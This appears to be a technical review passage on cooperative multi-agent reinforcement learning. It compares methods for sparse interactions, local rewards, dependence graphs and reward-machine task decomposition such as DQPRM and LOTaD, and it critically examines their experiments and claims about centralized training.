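Zhou and colleagues compared four methods on small maps with two robots. Each method started from what the robots had learned alone and then trained for 2,000 episodes. The table shows the average number of steps in the final episode over 50 runs. The last column covers a method that learns a value for every joint state and action.

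| Map | Best possible | Independent learners | CQ-learning | NegoSI | Full joint table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUNY | 10 | 10.38 | 10.70 | 10.92 | 12.98 |
| MIT | 18 | 18.67 | 19.81 | 21.29 | 19.81 |
| ISR | 6 | 13.11 | 8.91 | 7.48 | 8.36 |
| PENTAGON | 8 | 14.18 | 15.32 | 10.30 | 8.55 |

On SUNY, each robot has three equally short routes, and ignoring the teammate worked best. On PENTAGON, the routes the robots learned alone conflict, and independent learners needed almost twice the minimum number of steps. CQ-learning did even worse, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to robots repeatedly colliding and bouncing back.

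They also simulated a warehouse on a 16 × 21 grid. With three robots, the full joint table would have needed 4,291 gigabytes of memory, versus about 2 megabytes for the sparse methods, so they compared only NegoSI and CQ-learning. They trained each method for 8,000 episodes.

| Robots | Tasks per robot | CQ-learning, steps per episode | NegoSI, steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 456.9 | 449.9 |
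| 3 | 10 | 177.3 | 168.7 |

NegoSI's final policies were 1.5% and 4.9% faster. With two robots, it was also ahead throughout training. Zhou and colleagues report that it took 38% less time with two robots, but this is running time (2,227 seconds instead of 3,606), not samples. The episode counts exclude the steps the robots spent learning alone. QMIX did not yet exist, so the results do not show how these methods compare with it.

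### Local rewards in value decomposition

The older methods give each robot its own reward, whereas VDN and QMIX normally learn from the team total. Zohar, Mannor and Tennenholtz (2021), in *Locality Matters*, brought local rewards into value decomposition with a method called LOMAQ. It divides the agents into groups and learns a separate value function for each group's rewards. Each function F_J is monotonic in the agents' utilities, and training minimizes the sum of the groups' squared errors:

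Loss = Σ_J ( y_J − F_J(Q_1, …, Q_N) )²

The target y_J is group J's reward plus the discounted value of F_J at the next step. This is essentially QMIX when there is only one group. With one group per agent, training has N separate errors instead of one, which makes it much easier to tell which agents were responsible for which rewards.

The agents still cooperate because they share value functions. If a robot's action affects its neighbor, the robot's utility is also an input to the neighbor's value function, so the neighbor's losses can lower the robot's utility. LOMAQ uses a known graph of neighbors to leave the utilities of more distant agents out of each function.

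Smaller groups make the monotonic restriction stricter, because one set of utilities has to suit every group's value. Zohar and colleagues give an example with two agents and two actions, 0 and 1:

| Joint action | Agent 1's reward | Agent 2's reward | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| One chooses 0 and the other 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both choose 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

QMIX can represent the team reward if both agents have a higher utility for action 1. Agent 1's reward fits the same ranking, but agent 2's reward requires the opposite ranking because it drops from 2 to 1 when either agent switches from action 0 to action 1. Dividing the reward therefore breaks the monotonicity that the total had. LOMAQ can penalize such violations instead of forbidding them, but the agents' individual choices may then no longer form the best joint action.

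Zohar and colleagues tested LOMAQ with 15 agents on two tasks. In one, each agent must balance a pole on a cart connected to neighboring carts by springs. In the other, agents cover landmarks but can move only within their own regions, some of which overlap. LOMAQ learned faster and reached higher returns than all the methods they compared it with. Independent Q-learners with local rewards also learned quickly, but they settled on poorer policies because each pursued only its own reward. The methods that used the team reward learned slowly.

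If only the team reward is available, LOMAQ can learn to split it while the agents train. Learning the split delayed the agents' progress slightly, but they reached the same performance.

### Following influence through time

*Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (Le and Ta, 2026) uses the time one agent takes to affect another to assign credit. Suppose the two robots are 12 cells apart and each moves one cell per step. They cannot get in each other's way for about six steps, so the second robot's rewards before then are noise in the first robot's evaluation of its current action.

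The dependence graph has a link from agent j to agent i at every step where j can influence i's next state. To update agent j's policy, the method finds the first later step at which j's current action could have reached i, directly or through other agents, and counts i's rewards only from then on. If the action could not have reached i during that episode, the update leaves out i's rewards. When every agent can immediately affect every other, the method becomes an ordinary policy gradient with the team reward.

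Le and Ta prove bounds on how many samples are enough to reach a policy that small changes can hardly improve. Using the graph multiplies the bound by Γ/N². Here Γ adds up the largest expected value of γ^T over all ordered pairs of agents, where T is the number of steps before one can affect the other. Each agent also forms a pair with itself, for which γ^T is 1. For ten agents, this gives:

| When agents can affect one another | Γ | Bound relative to the ordinary policy gradient |
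|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 | 10% |
| After 20 steps, γ = 0.9 | 20.9 | 21% |
| After 20 steps, γ = 0.99 | 83.6 | 84% |
| Almost immediately | About 100 | About 100% |

A delay of 20 steps therefore helps a lot if the agents discount the future heavily, but not if rewards hundreds of steps ahead still matter.

Le and Ta compared three ways of using rewards with the same algorithms on six level-based foraging tasks. The scores are interquartile means (averages over the middle half of the results), and the graph was learned from data.

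| Algorithm | Own reward only | Team reward | Dependence graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| MAPPO | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

The learned graph did almost as well as a hand-built one that linked each agent to at most two others within two cells. On SMAClite, a lighter version of the StarCraft tasks, the learned graph brought no improvement.

### When local links connect the whole team

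Agents can depend on one another through long chains even if each has only a few neighbors. Syed and Bai (2025), in *Exploiting inter-agent coupling information for efficient reinforcement learning of cooperative LQR*, worked out exactly which other agents an agent has to consider in the linear quadratic regulator. In this standard control problem, the next state is a linear function of the current states and controls, plus noise, and the costs are quadratic. An agent's value depends on the agents that directly affect its cost, and on any others that can influence those agents through a chain of physical effects and observations. An agent that observes its neighbor may react to it and so pass the influence on.

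If an agent depends on only part of the team, it can learn its value function from fewer variables without any approximation. For high accuracy, Syed and Bai's sample bound grows with the cube of the number of agents it depends on, other things being equal. By this bound, an agent that depends on four of eight agents would need about an eighth as many samples as one that depends on all eight. In the worst case, an agent depends on the whole team, and the bound is the same as for centralized learning.

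In simulations with eight agents, the methods that used this structure needed fewer samples to perform well than the centralized baseline, a CTDE method in which each agent learned a value function of the whole team's states and controls. The baseline performed about as well once it had enough samples. Syed and Bai assume that the links are known in advance, and they do not establish whether their full algorithm converges.

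*Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by the same researchers, extends the idea to nonlinear problems. In one task, 40 warehouses form a ring, each linked only to its two neighbors. Over time, these links make every warehouse's value depend on all 40. The paper therefore also tests a truncated version, which ignores influences that take more than two steps to arrive. The table shows average rewards late in training over 15 runs, where closer to zero is better. The last task is to control the temperature in a building with 40 zones.

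| Method | 9 warehouses | 40 warehouses | 40 temperature zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact dependencies | −0.35 | −13.68 | −160.86 |
| Truncated to two steps | −0.36 | −13.73 | −174.43 |
| Additive critic, as in VDN | – | −14.72 | −462.66 |
| MADDPG | −0.42 | −18.09 | −1,311.87 |

The truncated version learned fastest on both tasks with 40 agents. In the ring, the exact version leaves out no agents, so its lead over MADDPG probably comes from learning a separate value for each agent's own reward. The additive critic improved on MADDPG by about three-quarters as much on both tasks with 40 agents, but its average penalty in the building was still almost three times that of the exact version.

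### What it costs to ignore an interaction

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Global Convergence of Independent Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, analyze independent learners that each receive their own reward. They define a dependence level E by comparing the real task with models in which each agent's next state depends only on its own state and action. A model's error is the largest difference between its probability for any outcome and the real probability, over all states and joint actions. E is the smallest error among these models, so it is zero if the agents' transitions are completely separate.

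For n agents that each earn between 0 and 1 per step, the analysis bounds how far independent Q-learning ends up from the best joint policy. With high probability, the gap after K steps is at most

(a term that shrinks roughly as 1/√K) + 8nγE/(1 − γ)³

More samples reduce only the first term. The second is a penalty for ignoring interactions and is proportional to E. If the reward does not split exactly into one part per agent, a similar term for the reward appears.

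The bound is far too loose to predict the actual loss. With two agents, γ = 0.9 and E = 0.01, the second term is 144, but the team's discounted reward can't exceed 20. The term is less than a tenth of that maximum only if E is below about 0.00014.

It also covers weak interactions but not strong ones that happen rarely. Suppose a robot always gets through the doorway when the way is clear and never when its teammate is standing there. A model that ignores the teammate must use one probability for both cases, so it is wrong by at least 1/2 in one of them. E is therefore at least 1/2, however rarely the robots meet there.

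When interactions are rare, a simple calculation gives a more useful limit on the loss from ignoring them. Suppose the team earns between 0 and R per episode, and the chance of any interaction in an episode is at most q, both under the policies the robots learn alone and under the best joint policy. Ignoring interactions then changes the estimated value of the separately learned policies or the best joint policy by at most qR. If each robot has learned its own part perfectly, the team earns on average at most 2qR less than under the best joint policy, or 2% of R when q is 1%.

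The condition on the best joint policy is essential. If two robots must lift a crate together once per episode, they may interact in only one step out of a thousand, but q is 1 under the best policy. Ignoring that interaction could lose the team the entire reward.

When a few agents account for most of the dependence, they can be treated as one agent. Jin and colleagues illustrate this with three agents, two of which may share information and act as one. E was 0.5, 0.75 or 0.875, depending on which two they joined. Over 100 runs, the grouping with the lowest E performed best with both algorithms they tested.

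### How to find the interactions

The designer often already knows where agents can affect each other. Zones of a building exchange heat through shared walls, and robots with fixed work areas can collide only where those areas overlap. In a simulator, the designer can also test for interaction by fixing one agent's state and action, varying a teammate's, and checking whether the first agent's next state or reward changes. Following chains of these effects then shows whether they stay local or connect the whole team. It also helps to check how often agents interact under good policies, because random behavior may rarely reach the places where interactions occur.

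CQ-learning and NegoSI compare rewards, so they can miss interactions that affect only transitions. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the penalty is 10 for a collision and 1 for an ordinary step, which makes collisions easy to detect. If the penalty for a blocked move were only the usual 1, two robots facing each other in the doorway would receive the same reward for each move as they had alone, even if neither ever got through. Comparing their next positions with those they had reached alone would reveal the problem immediately.

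Le and Ta's method learns the graph from transitions. To decide whether a teammate affects an agent, it uses two networks that predict the teammate's action. One receives only the teammate's state, and the other also receives the agent's state before and after the step. If the second network predicts the action noticeably better, the method infers that the action affected the agent's next state and adds a link. This test can miss influence that depends on a teammate's position rather than its action, such as when a parked robot blocks the way. The method also assumes that an agent's own state is enough to determine which teammates can affect it.

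Methods that learn which states involve interaction need many samples when interactions are rare. If an interaction occurs on average once in 10,000 steps, agents need about 30,000 steps for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Scharpff and colleagues add that these methods cannot guarantee the quality of their solution until they have found all the states that involve interaction.

Adding an unnecessary link mostly increases the number of samples needed, but omitting a real one can leave the team with the wrong policy however long it trains. Zohar and colleagues show how this can happen when LOMAQ learns to split a team reward. Two agents share one landmark, and the team receives a reward of 1 if at least one of them is on it. A learned reward with only one term per agent gives 1 for each agent on the landmark, so the total is 2 when both are there. With several landmarks, such a reward could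 lead two agents to the same one and leave another uncovered.

Adding a term for the pair (an interaction rank of 2) fixes the error, because this term can subtract 1 when both agents are present. But without a penalty on pair terms, the model put the whole reward into the pair term and left the individual terms at zero, so it predicted the team reward correctly but no longer separated the agents' contributions. A small penalty restored useful individual terms and kept the pair term for what the two agents do together.

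## How can a team task be divided so that each agent trains alone?

The methods for sparse interaction described above all train the agents together at some point. *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Neary, Xu and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that avoids joint training. A designer first writes the team's task as a reward machine, a finite automaton that tracks progress through the task and issues the reward. A simple procedure then splits the machine into one part per agent, and each agent learns its part in an environment without its teammates. The agents first act together when they perform the whole task.

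In the version published in 2021, Neary and colleagues also claim that the centralized training behind methods such as QMIX "can be sample inefficient", but their evidence comes from a different kind of learner.

### The buttons task

The main example has three agents on a 10 × 10 grid. Agent 1 has to reach a goal on the far side of a red region. A yellow region lies in agent 2's way and a green one in agent 3's. Each region stays off limits until the button of the same color has worked. One agent can press the yellow or the green button alone, but the red button works only when agents 2 and 3 stand on it together. The team has to proceed in this order:

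1. Agent 1 presses the yellow button, so agent 2 can cross the yellow region.
2. Agent 2 presses the green button, so agent 3 can cross the green region.
3. Agents 2 and 3 press the red button together, so agent 1 can cross the red region.
4. Agent 1 reaches the goal.

The team earns 1 only when agent 1 reaches the goal, so the reward is sparse. The interaction is sparse too, since the agents affect one another only through the three buttons.

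What agent 2 should do in front of the yellow region depends on whether agent 1 has already pressed the yellow button, which their positions alone don't show. A reward machine records this. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) developed the idea for single agents in *Reward Machines*. They argue that someone has to program the reward function anyway, so there is little reason to hide its structure from the learner. In one of their examples, an agent has to bring coffee to an office. The machine has one state for "no coffee yet" and another for "has coffee", and it gives a reward for a delivery only in the second. An agent that is given the machine's state can learn a separate behavior for each part of the job.

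A reward machine consists of a finite set of states, a starting state, a set of events, a function that gives the next state after each event, and a function that gives the reward for each change of state. Its states correspond to stages of the task, and calling them "stages" avoids confusion with the environment's states. A labeling function maps the situation on the grid to events. Neary and colleagues use only machines that give a reward of 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise.

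Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesising Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, who repeated the experiment, list eight events for the buttons task. Three are the working of the yellow, green and red buttons, and one is the arrival at the goal. The other four are agent 2 or agent 3 stepping onto or off the red button. The machine then has eight stages:

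| Stage | Situation | Events that lead on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | Yellow → 1 |
| 1 | Yellow region open | Green → 2 |
| 2 | Green region open, nobody on the red button | Agent 2 steps on → 3; agent 3 steps on → 4 |
| 3 | Only agent 2 on the red button | Agent 3 steps on → 5 |
| 4 | Only agent 3 on the red button | Agent 2 steps on → 5 |
| 5 | Both on the red button | Red → 6 |
| 6 | Red region open | Goal → 7, reward 1 |
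| 7 | Task complete | None |

If an agent steps off the red button too early, the machine goes back a stage. In their 2020 preprint, Neary and colleagues also included events for entering a region too early, which move the machine to a failure stage it cannot leave.

### One machine per agent

The designer divides the task by giving each agent a set of events it can register. An event in more than one agent's set is a shared event. Here, agents 1 and 2 share yellow, agents 2 and 3 share green, and all three share red.

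Each agent's own machine, the projection of the team's machine onto its event set, follows mechanically:

1. Delete every transition whose event is not in the agent's set.
2. Merge any stages that a deleted transition connected.
3. Keep the remaining transitions.
4. Count a merged stage as complete if it contains the team's final stage.

For agent 1, this deletes green and all the stepping on and off, which merges stages 1 to 5 into one. While agents 2 and 3 arrange to press the red button, agent 1 only has to wait. The three machines look like this:

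| Agent | Events | Its stages, as groups of team stages | Sub-task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yellow, red, goal | 0 / 1–5 / 6 / 7 | Press yellow, wait for red, go to the goal |
| 2 | Yellow, green, red, its own steps on and off red | 0 / 1 / 2, 4 / 3, 5 / 6, 7 | Wait for yellow, press green, stay on red until it works |
| 3 | Green, red, its own steps on and off red | 0, 1 / 2, 3 / 4, 5 / 6, 7 | Wait for green, stay on red until it works |

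Agents 2 and 3 earn their reward as soon as the red button works, because their machines do not distinguish stage 6 from stage 7. This is one of the main advantages of dividing the task. Shah, Lauffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Symbolic Task Decompositions for Multi-Agent Teams* that with a single machine for the team, an agent that stands still while its teammates finish the task earns as much as they do. Their method uses sub-task machines in joint training, so agents can have this advantage without training alone.

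### Checking that the parts make up the whole

A careless choice of events could produce sub-tasks that, when combined, differ from the original task. Neary and colleagues test for this using the parallel composition of the agents' machines, which runs them side by side. An event moves only the machines of the agents it belongs to, and a shared event can happen only when all of those machines are in states that allow it.

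The three machines have 4, 5 and 4 stages, so there are 80 combinations, but only eight can occur. At the start, for example, yellow is the only possible event. Green is not possible because agent 2's machine has not yet registered yellow, and agent 3's machine cannot register a step onto the red button before green. The eight correspond exactly to the team's eight stages.

The formal condition is that the composition and the team's machine are bisimilar. This means that one can pair up their stages so that

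- the two starting stages form a pair,
- the stages in each pair are either both complete or both incomplete, and
- any event that is possible in one stage of a pair is also possible in the other, and leads to another pair.

If this holds, a sequence of events completes the team's task exactly when it completes every agent's sub-task.

If the designer left green out of agent 3's set, the agent's machine would allow it to step onto the red button at the start. The team's machine does not allow this, so the check would fail. The designer could then add events to the set and check again. A standard algorithm does the comparison in time proportional to the number of events multiplied by the total number of stages in the two machines.

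This check does not catch every bad division. Neary and colleagues' example of a bad division omits yellow from agent 1's set, so nothing in agent 1's machine requires it to press the yellow button. The division would still pass the check, because yellow would remain in agent 2's set and the composition would have the same eight stages in the same order.

It fails a separate condition on the labeling function, which the designer must also check. The team's function must return an event exactly when the individual functions of all agents that share the event return it. Agent 2 cannot tell from its own position whether someone is pressing the yellow button, so it cannot be the only agent responsible for that event.

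Neary and colleagues' theorem also states, incorrectly, that if the team has not completed its task, no agent has completed its sub-task. In the buttons task, agents 2 and 3 complete their sub-tasks when the red button works, while agent 1 is still on its way to the goal. The proof covers only the correct part of the theorem, and the rest of the method uses only that part.

### Training with simulated teammates

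Neary and colleagues call their learning method decentralized Q-learning with projected reward machines (DQPRM). Each agent is alone on the grid and keeps one Q-table for each stage of its machine. A training step works as follows:

1. The agent chooses an action using the table for its current stage u.
2. Its labeling function returns at most one event for its new position.
3. If the event belongs to this agent alone, the machine moves to the next stage. If it is a shared event, the machine moves with probability 0.3 and otherwise stays where it is.
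4. The agent receives 1 if its machine has just reached its final stage and 0 otherwise. It then updates the table for stage u:

q_u(s, a) ← (1 − α) q_u(s, a) + α [ r + γ max q_u′(s′, a′) ]

Here u′ is the stage after the step, so the value of later stages passes back to earlier ones.

The random signal in step 3 stands in for the teammates. An agent's labeling function returns a shared event whenever, as far as that agent can tell, the event could be happening. Agent 2 cannot see agent 1, so at the start the yellow event is possible at every step. The yellow region therefore opens after 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 steps on average, wherever agent 2 is. The red button also takes 3.3 steps on average, but agent 2 has to stand on it the whole time.

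With γ = 0.9, standing on the red button has a value q = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9q, so q is about 0.81. Stepping off would delay the reward, so agent 2 learns to stay. Staying is also right in the real team, even if agent 3 takes 20 steps to arrive, because agent 2's situation looks the same at every step of the wait.

With simulated teammates, an agent doesn't have to rely on real teammates reaching the meeting place at the same time by chance. An agent that is there in 10 of every 100 steps while exploring gets a successful meeting in 3 of those 10, however many teammates it will later have.

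The scheme also prevents the failure in the crate game, where agents learn not to lift because their teammates usually don't. In this scheme, a simulated teammate always helps eventually. Neary and colleagues describe this as an optimistic approach with idealized teammates.

The optimism can lead to poor choices if an agent has an alternative to waiting. At γ = 0.9, waiting for an event that happens with probability 0.3 per step multiplies the value of what follows by 0.27/0.37 ≈ 0.73, about the same as a certain delay of three steps. An agent would therefore wait for a teammate to open a door rather than take a detour that takes four extra steps. If the real teammate needs 20 steps to reach the button, the detour is better. The buttons task offers no such choice, so the experiments do not test this.

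*Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* (2025) also trains each agent alone and simulates signals from teammates by making their events occur at random.

### Acting as a team

During execution, each agent follows its own tables and tracks its progress with its own machine. Communication replaces the random signal. When an agent's labeling function returns a shared event, the agent asks every teammate that shares the event whether theirs has returned it too. If all of them confirm, their machines change state together; otherwise, none does. For example, if agent 2 reaches the red button first, its function returns red but agent 3's does not, so agent 2 keeps waiting.

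The agents exchange far less information than a fully centralized learner needs. The buttons task has only three shared events. Under the literal rule, agent 2 would have to ask about the yellow button at every step until agent 1 pressed it, but a single message from agent 1 at that point would be enough.

DQPRM removes joint training but requires agents to exchange messages during execution, which value decomposition methods such as QMIX do not. If messages fail, an agent may wait forever for a button press that has already succeeded.

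### What the method assumes

The designer has to supply much of what a joint learner would find out by itself:

- **A correct reward machine.** The designer must know the stages of the task and their order. A machine has finitely many stages, so it cannot express every possible reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of a reward that depends on an unlimited count of visits to a place.
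- **A division of the events.** Someone has to decide which agent registers which events, and the result must pass both checks.
- **Independent movement.** Each agent's next position depends only on its own position and action. Agents therefore cannot block or push one another. In the ten-agent task below, all ten stand in the same cell.
- **Events that agents can detect locally.** Each agent can register at most one event per step. For every event, at least one agent must be able to prevent it by being in the wrong place.

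If closed regions physically block the way, the buttons task violates the strict form of the third assumption, because whether agent 2 can enter the yellow region depends on what agent 1 has done. *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* states the assumption more accurately by allowing an agent's movement to depend also on the stage of its own machine. The task satisfies this version because agent 2's machine registers the yellow button press.

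Shah and colleagues object that agents in real tasks often interfere with each other. For instance, an agent that has finished its own sub-task might block a teammate's path.

### How often will the team succeed?

Neary and colleagues also bound the team's chance of success. Since each machine pays 1 for success and 0 otherwise, its expected reward without discounting is the probability of success. Let V be the team's probability and V_i agent i's probability of completing its sub-task. For N agents,

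max{ 0, V_1 + … + V_N − (N − 1) } ≤ V ≤ min{ V_1, …, V_N }

The team succeeds only if every agent does, so it cannot succeed more often than its least reliable member. The lower bound is the team's success rate when the agents never fail in the same episode. For example, if two agents succeed with probability 0.9 and 0.8, they fail in 10% and 20% of episodes. The team fails in 30% of episodes if these failures never coincide and in 20% if they coincide as often as possible, so its success rate is between 0.7 and 0.8.

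| Agents' success rates | Lower bound | If failures are independent | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.8 |
| Ten agents at 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Ten agents at 0.995 | 0.95 | 0.951 | 0.995 |
| Twenty agents at 0.95 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.95 |

For large teams, the bounds are of little use unless every agent is extremely reliable. The structure of some tasks allows a better estimate. In the buttons task, agent 1 cannot finish until the red button has worked, and by then the other two sub-tasks are complete, so the team's success rate equals agent 1's.

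A more serious limitation is that each V_i is the agent's success rate with its real teammates, not the rate it reached alone. Training ten agents separately to 95% therefore doesn't guarantee that the team will succeed at least half the time. The agents have to act together to measure the rates that the bounds require, and then one can count the team's successes directly.

Varricchione and colleagues prove similar bounds for their own machines. These bounds compare the team's machine with the agents' machines under one fixed joint policy, and don't cover how the agents learned that policy. They therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that agents are equally likely to succeed whether they train individually or together.

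Agents can succeed when they train alone but fail as a team. Suppose two agents complete a task by meeting at either of two places, one on the left and one on the right. The machine has one shared event for each place, and the division passes both checks. Agent 1 starts near the left place and agent 2 near the right one. When each trains alone, it learns to go to the nearer place and wait. Its simulated partner soon appears there, so both agents succeed in every episode. In the team, they wait in different places and never succeed. The bounds still hold, because both V_i are 0 in the team.

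The designer can fix this by removing one of the meeting places from the machine. But the example shows that the guarantee covers only the division of the task. If the agents complete their sub-tasks together, they complete the team's task, but agents trained alone may not complete those sub-tasks among real teammates.

The guarantee also does not cover speed. Suppose an agent must press a button for a waiting teammate and pick up a parcel, in either order. If both orders take the agent equally long, its own machine gives it no reason to press the button first, even though doing so would let the team finish sooner.

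### The experiments

Neary and colleagues tested DQPRM on the buttons task and two rendezvous tasks, one with two agents and one with ten. In a rendezvous task, all the agents must be in a particular cell at the same time before each goes to its own goal. All three tasks use 10 × 10 grids and give each agent five actions. An agent that tries to move has a 2% chance of slipping into a neighboring cell.

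They compared DQPRM with three other methods, all of which train the agents together:

- The fully centralized learner keeps one Q-table for the whole team, with an entry for every combination of positions, joint action and stage.
- Independent Q-learners (IQL) each have their own table, plus a memory of which buttons have worked or whether the rendezvous has taken place.
- Hierarchical independent learners (h-IL) have the same memory and learn on two levels. A high-level policy picks an option, such as going to the yellow button, and a low-level policy learns to carry it out.

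All methods used γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.8. Agents chose actions at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(q/0.02), where q is the action's value, so an action valued 0.1 higher than another was about 150 times as likely. The researchers ran each method ten times per task. At regular intervals, they had the agents perform the task as a team without learning and recorded the median number of steps the agents needed.

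In the two-agent rendezvous, DQPRM learned far faster than the fully centralized learner, by a factor of 200 according to the preprint. But the hierarchical learners did slightly better than DQPRM.

DQPRM learned the ten-agent rendezvous task, while neither IQL nor h-IL found a successful policy within the allowed number of steps. Simulated teammates should help most in this task, since ten exploring agents hardly ever meet by chance.

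In the buttons task, DQPRM quickly found a policy that finished 20 steps sooner than the hierarchical learners' policy. Neary and colleagues think this is because they had restricted the options in h-IL. For example, agent 1 could not choose to head for the goal until the red button had taken effect, whereas a DQPRM agent can walk to the edge of the red region while it waits.

In the preprint, by contrast, neither IQL nor the hierarchical learners learned to complete the buttons task. Between the two versions, Neary and colleagues changed how the agents explored and reduced the chance of slipping from 5% to 2%. The hierarchical learners may therefore have failed in the preprint because of the settings and not because of joint training.

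In 2026, Varricchione and colleagues repeated the ten-agent rendezvous and the buttons task with the original code to compare the hand-written machines with program-generated ones. Both kinds worked about equally well. They also trained 25 agents on the rendezvous, which took about as many steps per agent as training ten. Producing the team's machine became the bottleneck, since part of that process took 23 hours.

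The later paper gives the chance of slipping as 20% and the exploration constant as 0.2, both ten times the original values, although it describes the setup as the same. One of the two papers probably contains misprints. The new experiments on these tasks included no jointly trained method, so the comparison with joint training still depends on the original results.

### How the steps were counted

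In Neary and colleagues' graphs, one training step of DQPRM means one step by each agent. Because the agents train in separate environments, each step on the graph takes as many environment steps as the team has agents (two, three or ten), compared with one for a jointly trained team.

Counting environment steps reduces the advantage over the fully centralized learner from a factor of 200 to 100. In the same task, it considerably widens the hierarchical learners' small lead. The ten-agent result depends little on how samples are counted, because the other methods never learned the task within their budget.

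If Varricchione and colleagues counted steps the same way, their 250,000 training steps on the buttons task were 750,000 environment steps, and their 150,000 training steps on the rendezvous task were 1.5 million environment steps for ten agents and 3.75 million for 25.

The step counts also exclude tests. Varricchione and colleagues tested the team after every 1,000 training steps, and a failed test with ten agents lasted 1,000 steps. Until the ten agents succeed, testing therefore uses as many steps in the shared environment as the graph shows for training. The agents don't learn from these test steps, but on physical robots they would take as much time as training steps. Joint training needs tests too, but the training itself also provides some evidence of how well the team works.

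### Does this show that CTDE is inefficient?

In their discussion of related work, Neary and colleagues describe QMIX and similar methods as successful, but add that the centralized training these methods require can be sample-inefficient. As evidence, they cite their own centralized learner's result on the two-agent rendezvous. This claim is not in the earlier preprint.

Neary and colleagues tested a fully centralized learner, which has far more to learn than VDN or QMIX, so the result does not concern CTDE.

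Training each agent alone requires much smaller tables. Suppose the machine for the rendezvous task tracks which agents are at the meeting point and, after the meeting, which have reached their goals. With two agents, it has 2² + 2² = 8 stages. The centralized learner then needs 100 × 100 positions × 25 joint actions × 8 stages, or 2 million entries. Each DQPRM agent needs 100 positions × 5 actions × 4 stages, or 2,000 entries, so two agents need 4,000. With three agents, the centralized learner would need 2 billion entries, which matches the figure that Neary and colleagues give as their reason for not running the centralized learner on larger teams.

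A tabular version of VDN would also stay small. If each agent saw its own position and the stage of the team's machine, its table would need 100 × 5 × 8 = 4,000 entries, or 8,000 for both agents. VDN would avoid nearly all the growth that made the centralized learner slow. Neary and colleagues ran neither VDN nor QMIX on any of their tasks, so it is unknown whether VDN would also learn quickly. In other two-agent tasks, as reported earlier, VDN did much better than a fully centralized learner.

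The hierarchical learners are further evidence against the claim. They also trained at the same time in the same environment, yet they slightly outperformed DQPRM on the task that Neary and colleagues cite. Joint training therefore can't be what made the centralized learner slow on that task. The joint table is the more likely cause.

The experiments do show that a fully centralized table is a poor choice even for two agents, and that DQPRM can solve tasks with sparse rewards on which two kinds of jointly trained independent learner fail. The second result still doesn't isolate the effect of training alone. DQPRM differed from the other methods in three ways at once:

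- Its agents trained without their teammates.
- They received a reward for completing their own sub-tasks.
- Random signals took the place of the teammates' cooperation.

Neary and colleagues say that more frequent reward is part of the explanation. A jointly trained team could receive the same sub-task rewards and practice with simulated signals some of the time.

The claim may still be true of tasks like these. In the ten-agent rendezvous, QMIX, like IQL, would be unable to learn from a reward that the agents never reach. But if both failed, as they did on the warehouse tasks, that would suggest the cause was sparse reward, not centralized training.

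A direct test would run VDN and QMIX on the same three tasks and give their agents the stage of the reward machine as an input. One version would use only the team's reward, and another would add the sub-task rewards. DQPRM's total would have to include the environment steps from all its separate runs. If QMIX with sub-task rewards still needed many more steps than DQPRM, that would be evidence that training together wastes samples. The saving would come from dividing the reward if QMIX needed about as many steps as DQPRM.

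## What if the division is unknown or the agents get in each other's way?

DQPRM can train agents separately only if a designer supplies a reward machine and a division that passes the bisimilarity check, and the agents don't interfere with one another. Later methods drop one or more of these requirements. Some go back to training the agents together, while others need more knowledge about the environment.

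### Choosing among many divisions

Even a small task can have millions of possible divisions. In the buttons task, each of the eight events can belong to any non-empty group of the three agents. This gives seven options per event and 7⁸ = 5,764,801 divisions before any checks.

In 2023, Smith, Neary and Topcu published ATAD, a method that automatically searches for a valid division. As Shah and colleagues describe it, the designer can require or forbid events for each agent and specify how useful each event would be to that agent. ATAD favors valid divisions that give agents few events, spread the events evenly and assign them where they are most useful.

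ATAD scores the divisions before training, so it cannot use what the agents learn about the environment. Shah and colleagues' own method, LOTaD, chooses a division while the agents learn. In their main example, Repairs, three robots move on a 7 × 12 grid. First, any two robots must meet at headquarters. Then robots must visit a red and a yellow station, in either order. Two robots could meet while the third gets ready to visit both stations, or two robots could visit one station each. The fastest division depends on the layout, which the robots do not know in advance.

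LOTaD works as follows:

1. Before training, a program generates the ten valid divisions with the best ATAD scores, without using any estimates of how useful events are.
2. At the start of each episode, a bandit rule picks one of the ten. The rule, called upper confidence bound, favors divisions whose sub-tasks have earned high rewards but adds a bonus for those it has rarely tried.
3. The agents play the episode together. Each earns a reward for its own sub-task and a smaller one if the team completes the whole task.
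4. The method updates its record of how well each sub-task went.

All agents share one neural network, which receives the chosen division as an input. A robot that learns to reach headquarters under one division can therefore use this skill under another.

Shah and colleagues compared LOTaD with two baselines, using PPO for all three. One baseline kept a single division chosen by ATAD, and the other gave every agent the whole task. LOTaD did best in all five environments (Repairs, two button tasks and two Overcooked kitchens), with five seeds each. The ATAD baseline was inconsistent because many divisions tied for the best score and it picked one arbitrarily. LOTaD's learning curves show the best result among its ten divisions at each point, which favors it slightly over a baseline with only one.

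Agents given the undivided task always did worst, which Shah and colleagues attribute to its sparse reward. Dividing the reward can therefore help a lot, even when agents train together.

In a task with two agents and four buttons, LOTaD learned less well with very few or very many candidate divisions. A short list may not contain a good division, and a long one takes more episodes to explore.

### Where the reward machine comes from

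LOTaD still needs a reward machine for the team. Varricchione and colleagues generate one from a description of the goal in a fragment of Alternating-time Temporal Logic, which can express statements such as "these three agents have a joint strategy that eventually gets agent 1 to the goal". A model checker, a program that tests whether such a statement is true, searches a simplified model of the environment for a strategy. Another program turns this strategy into a reward machine for the team and divides it, and each agent then trains alone.

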